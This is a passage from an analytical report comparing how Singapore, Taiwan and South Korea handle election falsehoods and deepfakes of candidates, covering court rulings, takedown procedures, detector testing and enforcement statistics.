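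That argument would not cover a blocking order, which stops people from reading a post. But the judges added that public order would justify any restriction, and they read public order as including trust in public institutions and fair elections. The constitutions of Singapore and India both list the permitted grounds for restricting speech, and neither list includes falsity. The Singapore judges were far more willing than the Bombay majority to fit a general power over falsehoods within the listed grounds.

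### How judges decide what a post says

The court set out five questions for a judge who reviews a direction:

1. What did the minister mean by the statement that the direction calls false?
2. Does the disputed material actually contain that statement?
3. Is it a statement of fact?
4. Is it false?
5. Could at least one internet user in Singapore see it?

For the second question, it is enough that "an appreciable segment" of potential readers, or a particular class of them, would find the statement in the material. The court refused to apply the defamation rule that a judge settles on one correct meaning. If a post has several reasonable readings and one of them is false, the minister may act, whatever the author intended. The judges suggested, without deciding, that an author might avoid an order by publicly disowning the false reading.

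The first question protects the recipient by holding the minister to the statement named in the direction. Judges may not uphold the direction on the basis of a different falsehood in the post. The High Court judge did this in the SDP's case, and the Court of Appeal said he was wrong.

The SDP's appeal shows how much depends on these two questions. Its article referred to "a rising proportion of Singapore PMETs getting retrenched" (layoffs of professionals, managers, executives and technicians). The minister said it was false that such layoffs were increasing, and the judges took her to mean their absolute number. They then held that some readers would take "proportion" to mean "number", because the article did not specify what it was a proportion of. The High Court had rejected that reading. Official figures showed fewer layoffs, so the party lost its appeal and the direction stood.

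The party won its challenge over a chart with a downward-sloping line marked "local PMET employment". The ministry's figures showed a rise, but they included permanent residents. Because the accompanying post repeatedly referred to Singaporeans, the judges found that readers would take "local" to mean citizens only. The party had therefore not made the statement that the minister called false, and the court set aside the half of one direction that concerned the chart. It did not need to decide whether employment among citizens had fallen. The minister had issued the direction on 14 December 2019, almost 22 months before the ruling.

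### Fact, opinion and reported allegations

POFMA covers only statements of fact, which the Act defines as those a reasonable person would consider "a representation of fact", regardless of the speaker's own view. The Online Citizen argued that the only fact its article stated was that Lawyers for Liberty had made the allegations, which was true. It had reported them neutrally and asked the ministry for comment.

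The judges rejected this. The allegations described a procedure in detail and were not "mere vague assertions in the nature of conjecture", so readers would take them as factual. The court also held that anyone who repeats a falsehood online communicates it, even in a neutral report, because Parliament had worried about falsehoods spreading rapidly in the form of news. The drawback is that a news site can receive a direction for accurately reporting an accusation, which is a routine part of journalism.

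The same test would settle most hard cases involving synthetic content. A minister could act against a deepfake that a reasonable viewer would take as a record of a real event, or against real footage with a false caption. An obvious parody would fall outside the Act, whatever tools its author used.

### Who has to prove what

The Act does not say whether the recipient must prove a statement true or the minister must prove it false. I-CONnect's *Giving Substance to Singapore's Fake News Law* lists this among the questions the court had to settle. Two High Court judges had given opposite answers two weeks apart. Justice Ang Cheng Hock put the burden on the minister, because the minister was restricting speech and had far more information. Justice Belinda Ang put it on the recipient, because the Act lists the grounds a recipient must establish.

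The Court of Appeal chose the recipient but made the first step easy. The recipient needs only a prima facie case of reasonable suspicion, meaning some material that might turn out to support an arguable case. The minister must then produce evidence to answer it, and the judge decides on the balance of probabilities without deferring to the minister's view of the facts. The judges gave three reasons for starting with the recipient:

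- Courts presume that officials act lawfully until someone offers a reason to doubt it.
- Otherwise people could make wild allegations and force ministers to disprove them.
- A minister has to state the basis for a finding in the direction, so the recipient knows what to answer.

This compromise is reasonable for disputes about employment statistics, which both sides can examine. It is harder on someone who reports what happens in an execution chamber, because nearly all the witnesses work for the state. The court accepted that officials' own knowledge can be enough to justify a direction, and the government's evidence was an affidavit from a senior prison official. The Online Citizen had obtained affidavits from a Malaysian lawyer who said that a former officer had described the practice to him. By the time of the hearing, its lawyer was no longer concentrating on proving the allegations,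 so the judges did not test one account against the other, though they called the allegations baseless.

### The record

The POFMA Office counts 92 cases up to July 2026, some with several directions, but does not sort them by the recipient's politics. The closest substitute is Goh's review of the 163 orders issued up to June 2024, which lists the three most frequent recipients. Alex Tan, who ran the States Times Review page and several others, received 27. The Online Citizen and its successor, Gutzy Asia, received 21, and Kenneth Jeyaretnam, who leads the opposition Reform Party, received 12. Together they received 60 orders, or 37% of the total. The share for all opposition politicians, activists and independent media must be higher, because that figure leaves out the SDP, other opposition politicians and activists such as Jolovan Wham.

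The 163 orders covered varied topics. Covid-19 accounted for 44, including one issued the same day as a claim that the government was hiding case numbers. Another 11 concerned the 2023 Ridout Road affair over ministers renting large state-owned houses. Orders came an average of 6.25 days after the post, but most commonly after one day.

Recipients have rarely overturned directions. Neither the POFMA Office nor Goh gives a total for court challenges. The SDP and The Online Citizen challenged four directions in the cases that led to the 2021 judgment, and judges set aside half of one. The SDP also challenged a direction from the 2020 election campaign and lost in the High Court. The Court of Appeal's *Singapore Democratic Party v Attorney-General* (2022) deals with its attempt to take the case further. Outside the courts, one correction direction, one targeted direction and one blocking order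 were cancelled in September 2023, according to the POFMA Office.

Critics and the government disagree about how to interpret these numbers. Carol Soon of the Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore research centre, told Goh that false statements are all over the internet but that ministers generally act against prominent political figures and activists. She took this as a sign that the government recognises their influence. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist, warned that politicians could one day abuse the power, and that the public would become cynical if ministers seemed to apply it unevenly. A direction can also harm its recipient well beyond the notice itself. Leong Mun Wai of the opposition Progress Singapore Party stepped down as its secretary-general in February 2024 to "take responsibility" for a direction.

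The government responds that the same people keep publishing falsehoods. In 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) defended an order requiring The Online Citizen to carry a correction in a printed newspaper as well as online. It said the site and its affiliates had received 25 correction directions in six years and had continued regardless. The article concerned the appointment of the Attorney-General, according to the Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2026). The Attorney-General defends ministers' directions in court.

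Some evidence suggests that ministers show restraint. In October 2021 the home affairs ministry wrote to eight people and a Facebook page that had misquoted Shanmugam. Eight of the nine apologised or corrected their posts, and only Wham, who did neither, received a direction. Counts of directions therefore leave out everyone who complied with a ministry's letter, some of whom may have been right.

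The low rate of reversal could mean that ministers choose clear falsehoods, or that few recipients have the money and evidence to go to court over a notice that has already had its effect. Either way, court review cannot correct a bias in which falsehoods ministers pursue. Because only the government can start a case, the pattern could be unfair even if every direction were accurate. An opposition politician whom a minister misquotes cannot ask the POFMA Office for a correction. Eugene Tan, a law professor, told Goh that some people may also assume a statement is probably true if no minister has acted against it.

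### The ban on fakes of election candidates

The Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) takes the decision away from ministers. It amended the laws on parliamentary and presidential elections. Members supported it unanimously (Teo, 2024, *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*), and it took effect on 22 January 2025.

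The ban runs from the writ that calls an election until polls close. CybersecAsia, a trade publication, lists four conditions that an item must meet:

- It is online election advertising, meaning that its purpose is to promote or harm a party's or candidate's chances.
- Someone generated or manipulated it digitally.
- It shows a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do.
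- It is realistic enough for people to believe it.

These conditions require a finding that the content is both synthetic and false. A crude cartoon fails the fourth condition. An authentic clip with a misleading caption fails the second, so a minister could act against the caption only under POFMA. The second condition does not mention AI, and ordinary video editing can meet it. The law covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones.

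The Returning Officer, who conducts the election, decides whether content breaches the rules. Candidates may ask for a review of content that depicts them, according to a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, *New Measures against Digitally Manipulated Content and Deepfakes during Elections*. They must declare that the depiction is false, and a candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration commits an offence and can lose the seat. If the Returning Officer finds a breach, MDDI's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* explains, the publisher, the platform or internet providers can be ordered to remove the item or block access to it. Ignoring such an order is an offence.

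The declaration is a sensible response to the liar's dividend, because the penalty for lying makes it riskier for a candidate to disown a genuine recording. But this works only if someone later proves the lie. During a short campaign, a candidate could get a genuine recording removed and face no penalty until after the vote. The risk is greatest for a private conversation with no second recording, where the Returning Officer would have little besides a detector's estimate to weigh against the candidate's word. In Taiwan, a police laboratory examines disputed recordings for candidates.

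The Returning Officer is also less independent than a judge. Singapore's Elections Department is part of the Prime Minister's Office, so the official who rules on a recording of the prime minister works in the prime minister's own office.

Singapore first applied the ban in the May 2025 general election, according to Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world*, an index by a company that sells voice-cloning and detection software. There is no reliable count of how many candidates complained or how many items the Returning Officer ordered removed, so it is not yet possible to judge from this election how accurate the procedure is.

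### The Online Safety Commission

POFMA and the 2024 ban give private individuals little help, because a minister must see a public interest to act under POFMA and the ban protects only candidates. In November 2025 Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill, which provides for an Online Safety Commission that victims of online harm can complain to directly. The commission can order people and platforms to remove or restrict harmful content. The harms in the law include "inauthentic material abuse", which covers realistic fakes of a person.

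The government planned to open the commission in the first half of 2026, initially for harms such as harassment, stalking, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and the abuse of intimate images, and to add inauthentic material at a later stage. Until that later stage begins, the subject of a false statement can use an older law, the Protection from Harassment Act. Under that Act, a court decides whether the statement is false before ordering anyone to correct it or take it down.

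## Taiwan: a police laboratory certifies deepfakes of candidates

In Taiwan, a candidate who appears in a suspected deepfake can pay the Criminal Investigation Bureau, a branch of the National Police Agency, to examine it. If the bureau confirms that it is a deepfake, the candidate can send the report to a platform, which then has two days to remove the recording or restrict access to it. This process comes closer to an official finding that content is synthetic than India's fact check unit or a Singaporean minister's direction does, because forensic staff examine the file itself. By late September 2026, more than three years after the law changed, the election commission had no record of any request to a platform.

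### From a candidate's complaint to a takedown

*Amendments to election and recall acts sent to Cabinet* (Hsieh and Liu, 2022) reported that the Interior Ministry wanted to ban using deepfakes to sway elections. The legislature changed the election laws in May 2023, in time for the January 2024 presidential election. Article 51-3 of the Public Officials Election and Recall Act sets out the procedure for local and legislative elections.

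The Act's current text, *公職人員選舉罷免法* (2026), lets candidates, prospective candidates, officials facing a recall vote and the leaders of recall petitions apply, but only about recordings of themselves. They can apply from the official election notice through the day before the vote. The notice typically comes 40 to 120 days before polling day (Lin, 2026, *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*).

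A recording counts as a deepfake if someone made it by computer synthesis or other technology, it shows the applicant saying or doing things they never said or did, and it could lead people to believe it is real. The definition resembles Singapore's test for fakes of candidates, which also requires both synthesis and falsity. Software can help detect synthesis, but the police also have to judge whether the content is false and could be taken as real.

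The applicant fills in a form, pays a fee and gives the recording to the police. The Act leaves the size of the fee, the file formats and the contents of the police report to Interior Ministry regulations. It sets no deadline for the police, though a test with the software reportedly took half an hour in 2023.

If the report confirms a deepfake, the candidate sends a written request and the report to the broadcaster or platform, with a copy to the election commission in charge. Within two days of receiving the request, a broadcaster must stop airing the recording, and a platform must restrict access to it or remove it. Under Article 110, a company that does not comply faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (roughly US$6,400 to US$320,000 at 2023 exchange rates), and further fines if it misses a second deadline.

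The two days allowed to platforms could run past the vote. The 2026 local elections fell on Saturday 28 November, and candidates could still apply to the police on the Friday. Even if the police had answered that day, a platform could lawfully have left the recording up until Sunday.

The company must also keep the recording, its usage logs and details of whoever paid for it for six months, or longer if there is a lawsuit. Those records could help a person whose genuine recording was taken down, but only after the takedown. Article 51-3 gives the poster no hearing beforehand and no appeal against the police report. It also does not penalise a candidate who disowns a genuine recording, whereas a Singaporean candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration can lose the seat. The accuracy of the police test is therefore the main protection against a false claim.

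Criminal courts try people accused of spreading deepfakes. Under Article 104, anyone who spreads falsehoods to influence an election, in a way that could harm the public or another person, faces up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to seven years if they use a deepfake of a candidate, and courts can increase the sentence by up to half if the motive was profit. Prosecutors can bring a case whether or not the candidate has applied for a test under Article 51-3.

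### The inconclusive test of 2023

In 2023 a video of a man entering a hotel room with a woman spread online. The man resembled Cheng Wen-tsan, then vice premier. Cheng said repeatedly that the man was someone else and asked a lawyer to sue for defamation.

The Criminal Investigation Bureau ran the video through two commercial detectors. Deepware found no sign of a deepfake because the resolution was poor, while Sensity put the likelihood of a deepfake at 65%. Since the tools disagreed, the bureau declared the result inconclusive. Weber Lai, a professor of radio and television, described the test in the Taipei Times and wrote that the two programs and their equipment reportedly cost NT$20 million (about US$640,000).

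Detectors trained on different material often disagree, especially about blurred footage. But the two results in this case conflicted less than they seem to. If the video lacked the detail Deepware needed to detect a fake, its result was not evidence that the video was authentic, and the only other result was a score modestly above 50 percent.

How much a score of 65% should change a viewer's mind depends on what they thought beforehand. Suppose that in a test set with equal numbers of real and fake videos, 65% of the videos with this score were fake. The score would then multiply the odds that the video was fake by 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9. A viewer who thought the chance of a fake was 20% should move to about 32%, and one who started at 80% should move to about 88%. Cheng's critics and supporters could both have accepted the score and kept their original opinions.

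The bureau was right not to pick the answer that suited the vice premier. But its inconclusive result left Cheng with only a denial and a lawsuit, and Weber Lai complained that the investigation had failed to prove Cheng's innocence. Cheng was not described as a candidate, so Article 51-3 probably offered no remedy. The article would not have helped a candidate either, because a platform's duty begins only when it receives a report confirming a deepfake. An inconclusive report therefore has the same legal effect as a finding that the recording is authentic.

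A better detector might not have settled whether Cheng had the affair. He said the man in the video was somebody else, which could be true of a real video of a lookalike. A confident finding that AI wasn't used would then have been correct, but many viewers would have taken it as proof of the affair. Only evidence about the hotel, the date or the man's identity could settle the question.

### Findings by the Investigation Bureau

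The Justice Ministry's Investigation Bureau, a separate agency, also tests recordings. In August 2023 several newsrooms received an email with a 58-second clip that sounded like Ko Wen-je, a presidential candidate, claiming that people were paid NT$800 each to turn out for a rival, Lai Ching-te. The bureau tested the clip with detection software and announced its findings on 25 August. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *2024選舉查證筆記第一集* (2023) called the clip Taiwan's first AI-faked recording before an election.

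Before the January 2024 vote, the same bureau declared that someone had used deepfake technology to alter a video of Lai Ching-te, according to the Taipei Times' *Police probe ‘deepfake’ blackmail scam*. In the altered version, he said the opposition camps represented mainstream opinion. In one such video from the campaign, Lai seemed to praise two rivals whom he had criticised in the original. An original like that is much stronger evidence of alteration than a detector's score.

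Both findings were public announcements. The Act requires a police report for a takedown request, and the Investigation Bureau is not a police agency, so its findings would probably not have triggered the two-day deadline. Lin points out that the procedure was also unavailable in Ko's case because the clip appeared months before the election.

### The prosecutors' centres

For the 2026 local elections, the Supreme Prosecutors Office adopted a plan on 3 June that requires every district prosecutors' office to set up a centre for major disinformation, as Central News Agency's *Taiwan to Set Up Deepfake Response Centers for Year-End Local Elections* (2026) reports. The Taipei district office handles deepfake cases of national importance.

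The centres can act without waiting for a candidate to apply. They may issue public clarifications, notify platforms to remove an item, or ask the Criminal Investigation Bureau to have a website's address disabled. The two-day deadline in Article 51-3 applies only to a candidate's own request, so a platform that ignores a prosecutor's notice does not risk the fines for missing that deadline.

The Supreme Prosecutors Office said that the people depicted in deepfakes have the main responsibility for getting them removed and must pay for their own tests. Prosecutors and police can explain the procedure to them using flowcharts from the Central Election Commission, whose website has a form for the removal request to the platform.

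A public clarification is faster than a takedown and leaves the recording available for others to examine, much like a Singaporean correction notice. But it comes from the same authorities that may later prosecute the person who posted the recording. If an early clarification is wrong, they will have an interest in defending it. Unlike a Singaporean minister's direction, a prosecutor's press statement is not an order that can be appealed under the election law.

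### Police as judges of speech

Opposition politicians attacked the police's role on 16 July 2026, when the legislature's interior committee discussed preparations for the elections. Hsu Hsin-ying, a legislator from the main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), was also running for magistrate of Hsinchu County. The Interior Ministry reported that every police department had orders to form a team to investigate disinformation, using the Cabinet's standard that the content must be malicious, false and harmful.

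Hsu asked how ordinary officers could tell malicious falsehoods from free speech within a few hours when prosecutors and judges needed months. She feared double standards and the police becoming a tool for one political camp. She demanded clear, politically neutral rules for announcing that a claim is false before an investigation ends (廖, 2026, *揭深偽鑑識「中央有技術、地方沒招數」漏洞 徐欣瑩質疑：影響年底選舉恐動搖民主*).

Hsu also complained about equipment. The ministry's report said that candidates could apply for tests under Article 51-3 and that the Criminal Investigation Bureau had forensic software. She replied that only the central bureau had the software, while thousands of candidates across the country would turn first to their local police station. She asked what would happen if more than a hundred cases arrived on one day in the final week.

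Her arithmetic is plausible. At half an hour a test, one set of tools would take 50 hours to test a hundred recordings, before anyone checked the results or wrote the reports. More equipment at local stations would speed up testing, but it would also let less experienced officers certify deepfakes, which is hard to reconcile with her first complaint.

In its written report, the ministry argued that police would apply the Cabinet's standard and that candidates had a legal right to a test. Neither 廖 nor 李 (2026), in *揭「AI深偽抹黑」鑑識漏洞 徐欣瑩憂恐動搖年底選舉*, records a reply to her questions about capacity or neutrality. In June the Supreme Prosecutors Office had asked the Criminal Investigation Bureau and the Investigation Bureau to improve their detection skills and guarantee fast results, but the request gave local stations no equipment.

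Eight days after the hearing, a dispute over a satirical video strengthened her first complaint. Wei Chun-yu, a former KMT director who makes political satire, published a video about cooking oil contaminated with benzopyrene, a carcinogen. In it, a voice almost indistinguishable from that of Lai Ching-te, by then president, introduced itself as the chemical. The video promoted a KMT protest the next day.

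According to Lin's account, Wei said police came to his home within two days and asked whether he had made the video and would take it down. The National Police Agency said the officers went only to check facts and never asked him to remove it. The Criminal Investigation Bureau found that the narration had the characteristics of AI-generated audio, and the Interior Ministry said the video might involve forgery, defamation and breaches of personal data law. The President's Office argued that parody was protected but that using a person's voice without permission was not. The KMT accused the government of selective enforcement and attempted censorship. The video was still online in October.

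The finding that the video was synthetic was the least useful part of this dispute. A talking chemical is plainly not a recording of the president, and the disagreement was over whether anyone could take the video as Lai's own statement and whether satire should be exempt. A lawyer quoted in Central News Agency's *AI冒用總統聲音 法律專家：恐涉偽造文書等刑責* (2026) said that deepfakes are not always illegal, but that one that leads ordinary people to attribute it to the person imitated may involve forgery, fraud or defamation. Judges are better placed than a forensic laboratory to decide such questions. Lai was also not a candidate in the local elections, so Article 51-3 gave him no right to demand a takedown.

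### Deepfakes in the 2026 campaign

Some candidates used parts of the procedure. On 10 September the campaign of Chen Su-yueh, the ruling Democratic Progressive Party's candidate for magistrate of Changhua County, complained about paid Facebook and Threads advertisements that used AI to make her say things she had never said. *控AI深偽影片抹黑 陳素月競選團隊報案* (劉, 2026) reports that the campaign went to the police and demanded that the platforms remove the advertisements within two days under the Act.

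But according to Lin, press coverage about two weeks later reported that the election commission had still recorded no removal requests. The campaign may have sent its demand without a police report, or without copying the commission. Either way, the demand would not have met the Act's requirements, and the platforms could have treated it as an ordinary complaint.

Other cases went to prosecutors. Those in Yunlin County opened an investigation into a deepfake insinuating that the candidate Liu Chien-kuo had affairs with several female politicians (SETN, *AI深偽造假「劉建國情史」網路瘋傳！雲檢要查了*, 2026). A man who admitted reposting a defamatory fake image of Puma Shen, the ruling party's candidate for mayor of Taipei, received two years' deferred prosecution on condition that he attend legal education sessions (Focus Taiwan, *Man who reposted fake photo of Puma Shen granted deferred prosecution*, 2026). Prosecution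 may deter others, but it does little for a candidate who needs an official finding before polling day on whether the content is fake.

The best-documented finding of the campaign came from Fact Link, a fact-checking group outside the government. It examined a 23-second video that appeared to show Shen in a daze after taking drugs. Fact Link found the source, a Chinese internet user's video with the same background and details, and concluded that someone had swapped the face. A university specialist in AI image detection confirmed that part of the Shen video was AI-generated, according to Radio Free Asia's *台北市长选举热战 查核组织揭AI深伪影片* (2026). Readers could compare the two videos themselves, which nobody could do with the Cheng footage. But Fact Link's report had no legal force and did not require platforms to act within two days.

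In October a mock film poster showed Shen's opponent, Chiang Wan-an of the KMT, as a gunman eliminating his rivals. Chiang's campaign denied having made it and reported it to the police, according to *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026). The poster would probably fall outside the definition of a deepfake, because few people would take it for a photograph. It could still mislead voters about who had published it, and a forensic test of the image would not reveal who had.

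### What the counts include

Most figures about the campaign cover every kind of election disinformation, not just deepfakes, so they are easy to misread, and the ones below measure very different things. The count of fake videos comes from an investigation by the BBC and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter, summarised in 洪 (2026), *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Reported by |
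|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Requests to remove a deepfake under Article 51-3 | May 2023 to late September 2026 | Lin |
| 251 cases | Election disinformation of all kinds that police handled | 1 January to 16 November 2026 | Chew |
| 145 cases, 193 suspects | The part of those 251 cases that went on to judicial authorities | 1 January to 16 November 2026 | Chew |
| Over 500 | Fake videos against the ruling party from a network linked to China | One year | 洪 |
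| Over 2.5 million | "Controversial" messages from China that Taiwan's National Security Bureau detected | January to September 2026 | Chew |

Epoch Times' *刑事局揭六大選舉假訊息樣態* (2026) gives the start date for the police count. Smears against candidates and their associates were the most common type, and the count also includes invented opinion polls and rumours of vote-rigging. More than half of the cases came after the start of September, according to SETN's *選戰倒數10天！驚見「抹黑、作票傳言」滿天飛 刑事局：已查辦193人* (2026). A week earlier, SETN's *候選人根本沒說過！AI深偽影片盯上選舉 警狂抓「219件、176人送辦」* (2026) had reported 219 cases and 176 people in a story about deepfakes. Those figures look like an earlier total from the same general count, so the 219 cases are probably not all deepfakes.

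The zero is a count of requests to platforms, so it would not include a candidate who paid for a test and received an inconclusive answer. The count also stops two months before the vote, when the number of disinformation cases was rising quickly. These figures do not include how many candidates applied for a test in 2026 or what the bureau told them.

### Why the procedure goes unused

Lin, who wants the legislature to rewrite the law, blames its narrow scope. The videos in the BBC investigation mainly targeted Lai Ching-te, former president Tsai Ing-wen and Puma Shen, and only Shen was a candidate in November. The network also published videos that flattered some KMT candidates, and a candidate who benefits from a fake has little reason to pay for a test of it. Most of the videos came from accounts called "noxparable" or carried the watermark of one, and they had been spreading since May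 2025, long before any election notice.

Lin also objects that the definition of a deepfake sets no objective standard for how convincing a fake must be, which leaves the police to decide where satire ends. The Cheng case shows that a blurred or heavily compressed recording may never allow the certainty a report needs. Candidates may also prefer a quicker response, since within an hour they can deny a video, publish the original or report the fake to the platform, without paying the police or waiting for a report that may not help.

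Opening the procedure to all politicians year-round would fix the most obvious gaps. But it would also have let President Lai ask the police to certify Wei's video. If they had found the voice convincing enough, platforms would have had to remove or restrict the video during a protest against his government.

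## South Korea and the United Kingdom: two election commissions with different powers

South Korea's National Election Commission and the UK's Electoral Commission both searched social media for AI-generated fakes before local elections in 2026. The Korean commission can formally request that a website delete a post, and can report the person behind it to the police. By a week before the June vote, it had made 10,319 deletion requests. The British commission has no power over posts, and it referred ten items to platforms or the police. Much of the gap comes from South Korean law, which bans realistic AI campaign material close to an election even if it is accurate.

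### The 90-day ban

During South Korea's 2022 presidential campaign, an AI avatar of the candidate Yoon Suk Yeol answered questions from the public and became popular with voters in their twenties and thirties. In the local elections that June, some of his party's candidates used the avatar to fake endorsements from him. The election commission could do little because the law had no penalty for these fakes.

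According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), a National Assembly committee took up the problem in November 2023 and at first leaned towards allowing AI material that was clearly labelled. Jang Dong-hyeok, a committee member who now leads Yoon's former party, argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and that the potential for abuse was wide. The committee moved towards a ban, which the Assembly passed on 20 December 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*. The ban took effect in late January 2024, before that April's general election.

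Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act bans making, editing, distributing, screening or posting AI-generated sound, images or video for election campaigning if the material is "difficult to distinguish from reality". The ban applies from 90 days before a vote until polling day. Before that, campaigners may use realistic AI material if they label it clearly. Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025), which translates the clause, gives the penalty as up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (roughly US$6,800 to US$34,000).

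Singapore's ban on fakes of candidates and Taiwan's takedown procedure apply only if the person shown did not say or do the thing depicted. Article 82-8 has no such condition. During the 90 days, it would prohibit a cloned voice reading a speech that the candidate really gave, even with the candidate's consent and a label. It would not cover a real video with a false caption, so the commission would have to rely on the older offence of publishing false facts. The ban therefore avoids the problem of defining a fake, which Jang raised, but officials must still decide whether an item looks real and whether it counts as campaigning.

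### How the commission finds and tests posts

South Korea's election commission looks for violations itself, whereas in Taiwan a candidate has to pay for a police test before a platform has any duty to act. For the 2025 presidential election, the Korean commission assigned about 500 people from a special team on false information and slander and the online monitoring teams of 17 provincial and metropolitan commissions. According to Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election... National Election Commission Deploys Large-scale Surveillance Personnel*, they searched large online communities, asked the sites to block or delete fake videos, and opened an internal investigation if a post looked deliberate, which could end in a criminal complaint. For 2026, the commission set up a special team of 440 people as early as December 2025.

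The commission cannot delete anything itself, which Asia Business Daily reports as a weakness. Its requests are still more than suggestions, because courts treat them as official acts that a judge can annul. In April 2025 the commission also met the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization, an industry body for web portals and online communities, and asked the members to cooperate with the commission's requests. The two bodies announced that a deepfake is a violation if there is any possibility that voters will misunderstand it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. That standard is broader than the statute's "difficult to distinguish from reality", and a portal that adopts it will delete doubtful items.

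For the June 2026 elections, the government added a detector that the interior ministry developed with the National Forensic Service. It analyzes the overall flow of a video while also looking for traces of manipulation in particular areas, such as faces (Ahn, 2026). The ministry reports about 92% accuracy in validation. Korea JoongAng Daily describes a program called Aegis, from the forensic service and the Korea Electronics Technology Institute, which is probably the same tool. A commission official told the newspaper that staff were "increasingly dependent" on it because they could not tell many videos from real footage by eye.

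A tool like this gives monitors a quick second opinion, but the 92% figure does not separate missed fakes from authentic videos wrongly flagged. A detector also cannot determine whether a post counts as campaigning.

Some material is hard to check. In May 2026 a picture spread of a man in a party jacket, seen from behind, carrying shopping through a market. He resembled Cho Kuk, who was standing in a parliamentary by-election. The picture showed no face to analyse, and thousands of people had seen it by the time it emerged that AI had made it. Monitors also struggle to see what people share in private group chats on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app.

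### Ten thousand requests, few prosecutions

The commission's counts rose about 27-fold in one year. The police figures come from 최 (2026), *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*, and the 2026 count of requests comes from DigitalToday.

| Election | Deepfake posts the commission acted against | People police investigated | People police sent to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, April 2024 | 387 | no figure | no figure |
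| Presidential, June 2025 | 10,510 | 26 | 3 |
| Local, June 2026 | 10,319 by 27 May | 87 | 26 |

Better and cheaper AI tools probably explain much of the increase, and a larger search effort may explain some of it. The figures do not show how often the commission was wrong. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the commission had found 129 deepfakes by 16 February 2024 and had judged all of them illegal, but a count like that leaves out posts that staff examined and cleared.

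Very few of these cases go further. By 20 May 2026 the commission had made 8,832 deletion requests but issued only 32 warnings, two criminal complaints and one request for an investigation, or about one further step for every 250 requests. For nearly all the other posts, the commission made the only official judgement.

The police figures are a partial check. Police sent 30% of the deepfake suspects in 2026 to prosecutors, close to the 32% for election offences of all kinds. The other 70% were not necessarily falsely accused, because police may drop a case for reasons unrelated to whether the item was synthetic, such as a lack of proof that the suspect posted it.

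South Korea's commission filed its first criminal complaint over election deepfakes on 29 May 2025, five days before the presidential vote. It reported three YouTube channel operators, mainly over material about the two leading candidates, Lee Jae-myung and Kim Moon-soo. Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* lists 35 image posts showing candidates in prison uniform inside cells, and ten videos in which AI-generated newsreaders promoted or attacked candidates.

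The first fines for breaking the labelling rules came in December 2025, when a local branch of the commission in North Gyeongsang Province fined two people 5 million won each (about US$3,400), according to MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025). The same organisation therefore monitored the posts, found the violation and set the penalty.

A court has since ruled on a deepfake that the ban did not cover. In February 2026 a would-be candidate for mayor of a district in Ulsan posted a fake news report that Time magazine had chosen him to lead the district. AI had generated the newsreader's face and voice. The ban's 90-day period did not begin until 5 March, so the commission used a separate clause that increases the punishment for publishing false facts with a deepfake. He left the race two weeks after the complaint. On 3 December the Ulsan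 District Court announced a fine of 2 million won, in the first case the commission had reported under that clause, according to Segye Ilbo's *“타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가”* (2026). It was easy to establish whether Time had chosen him, but the judgment still came six months after the election.

People who allege that a campaign used deepfakes can face accusations too. In South Gyeongsang Province, police investigated claims that current and former officials had helped make deepfake videos for the governor's campaign. In August, a court refused to jail four suspects before trial, finding it unnecessary given their social ties and the evidence already secured (서울신문's *선거법 위반 혐의 경남도 전·현직 공무원 등 4명 구속영장 기각* (2026)). Someone had also filed a complaint accusing the whistleblower and the journalists who covered the story of spreading falsehoods. KNN's *'박완수 캠프 딥페이크 의혹' 신고자 등 무혐의* (2026) reports that police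 cleared the whistleblower and journalists in September, because they had seen evidence that officials ordered the videos and so had no reason to think the allegation false.

### Satire and fan posts

Article 82-8 has no exception for satire. A realistic AI-generated picture of a candidate in a prison cell may be a joke about a corruption case, but some viewers will take it for news, and it is illegal in both cases if the purpose is campaigning. The interior minister, Yoon Ho-jung, said in April 2026 that AI campaigning was illegal with or without a label (Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* (2026)).

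Deepfakes that praise a candidate are illegal on the same terms. In guidance from April 2025, the commission gave the example of a voter who makes a deepfake image or cloned voice of a candidate and posts it with a message of support (한국법률일보's *6·3 제21대 대통령선거에서 지지하는 예비후보자의 딥보이스 음성 또는 딥페이크 이미지를 제작해*). Officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that people often ask why they interfere with fans' posts. Some politicians also object, arguing that AI makes campaigning cheaper and that policing every supporter's post is unrealistic.

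Open Net Korea, which campaigns for free expression online, asked the Constitutional Court on 1 October 2025 to strike down the article. It argues that the ban covers true statements and opinions as well as lies. Its examples include a reconstruction of a proven event that nobody filmed, and a voter who uses a virtual persona for fear of retaliation. It cites the court's principle that in political speech freedom should be the rule and prohibition the exception. It also points out that, before the ban existed, the commission had said it could already act against deepfakes presenting false facts.

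The Ulsan conviction supports that last argument, because the court punished a deceptive video without using the ban. The ban's defenders can reply that a false-facts case requires an inquiry into what happened, which may take longer than the campaign, and that a label is lost as soon as someone copies the video without it. These are good arguments for deleting realistic deepfakes of candidates quickly, but much weaker ones for threatening a voter with seven years in prison over a labelled image that deceives nobody. The Constitutional Court does not appear to have ruled yet.

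### A deletion request that failed in court

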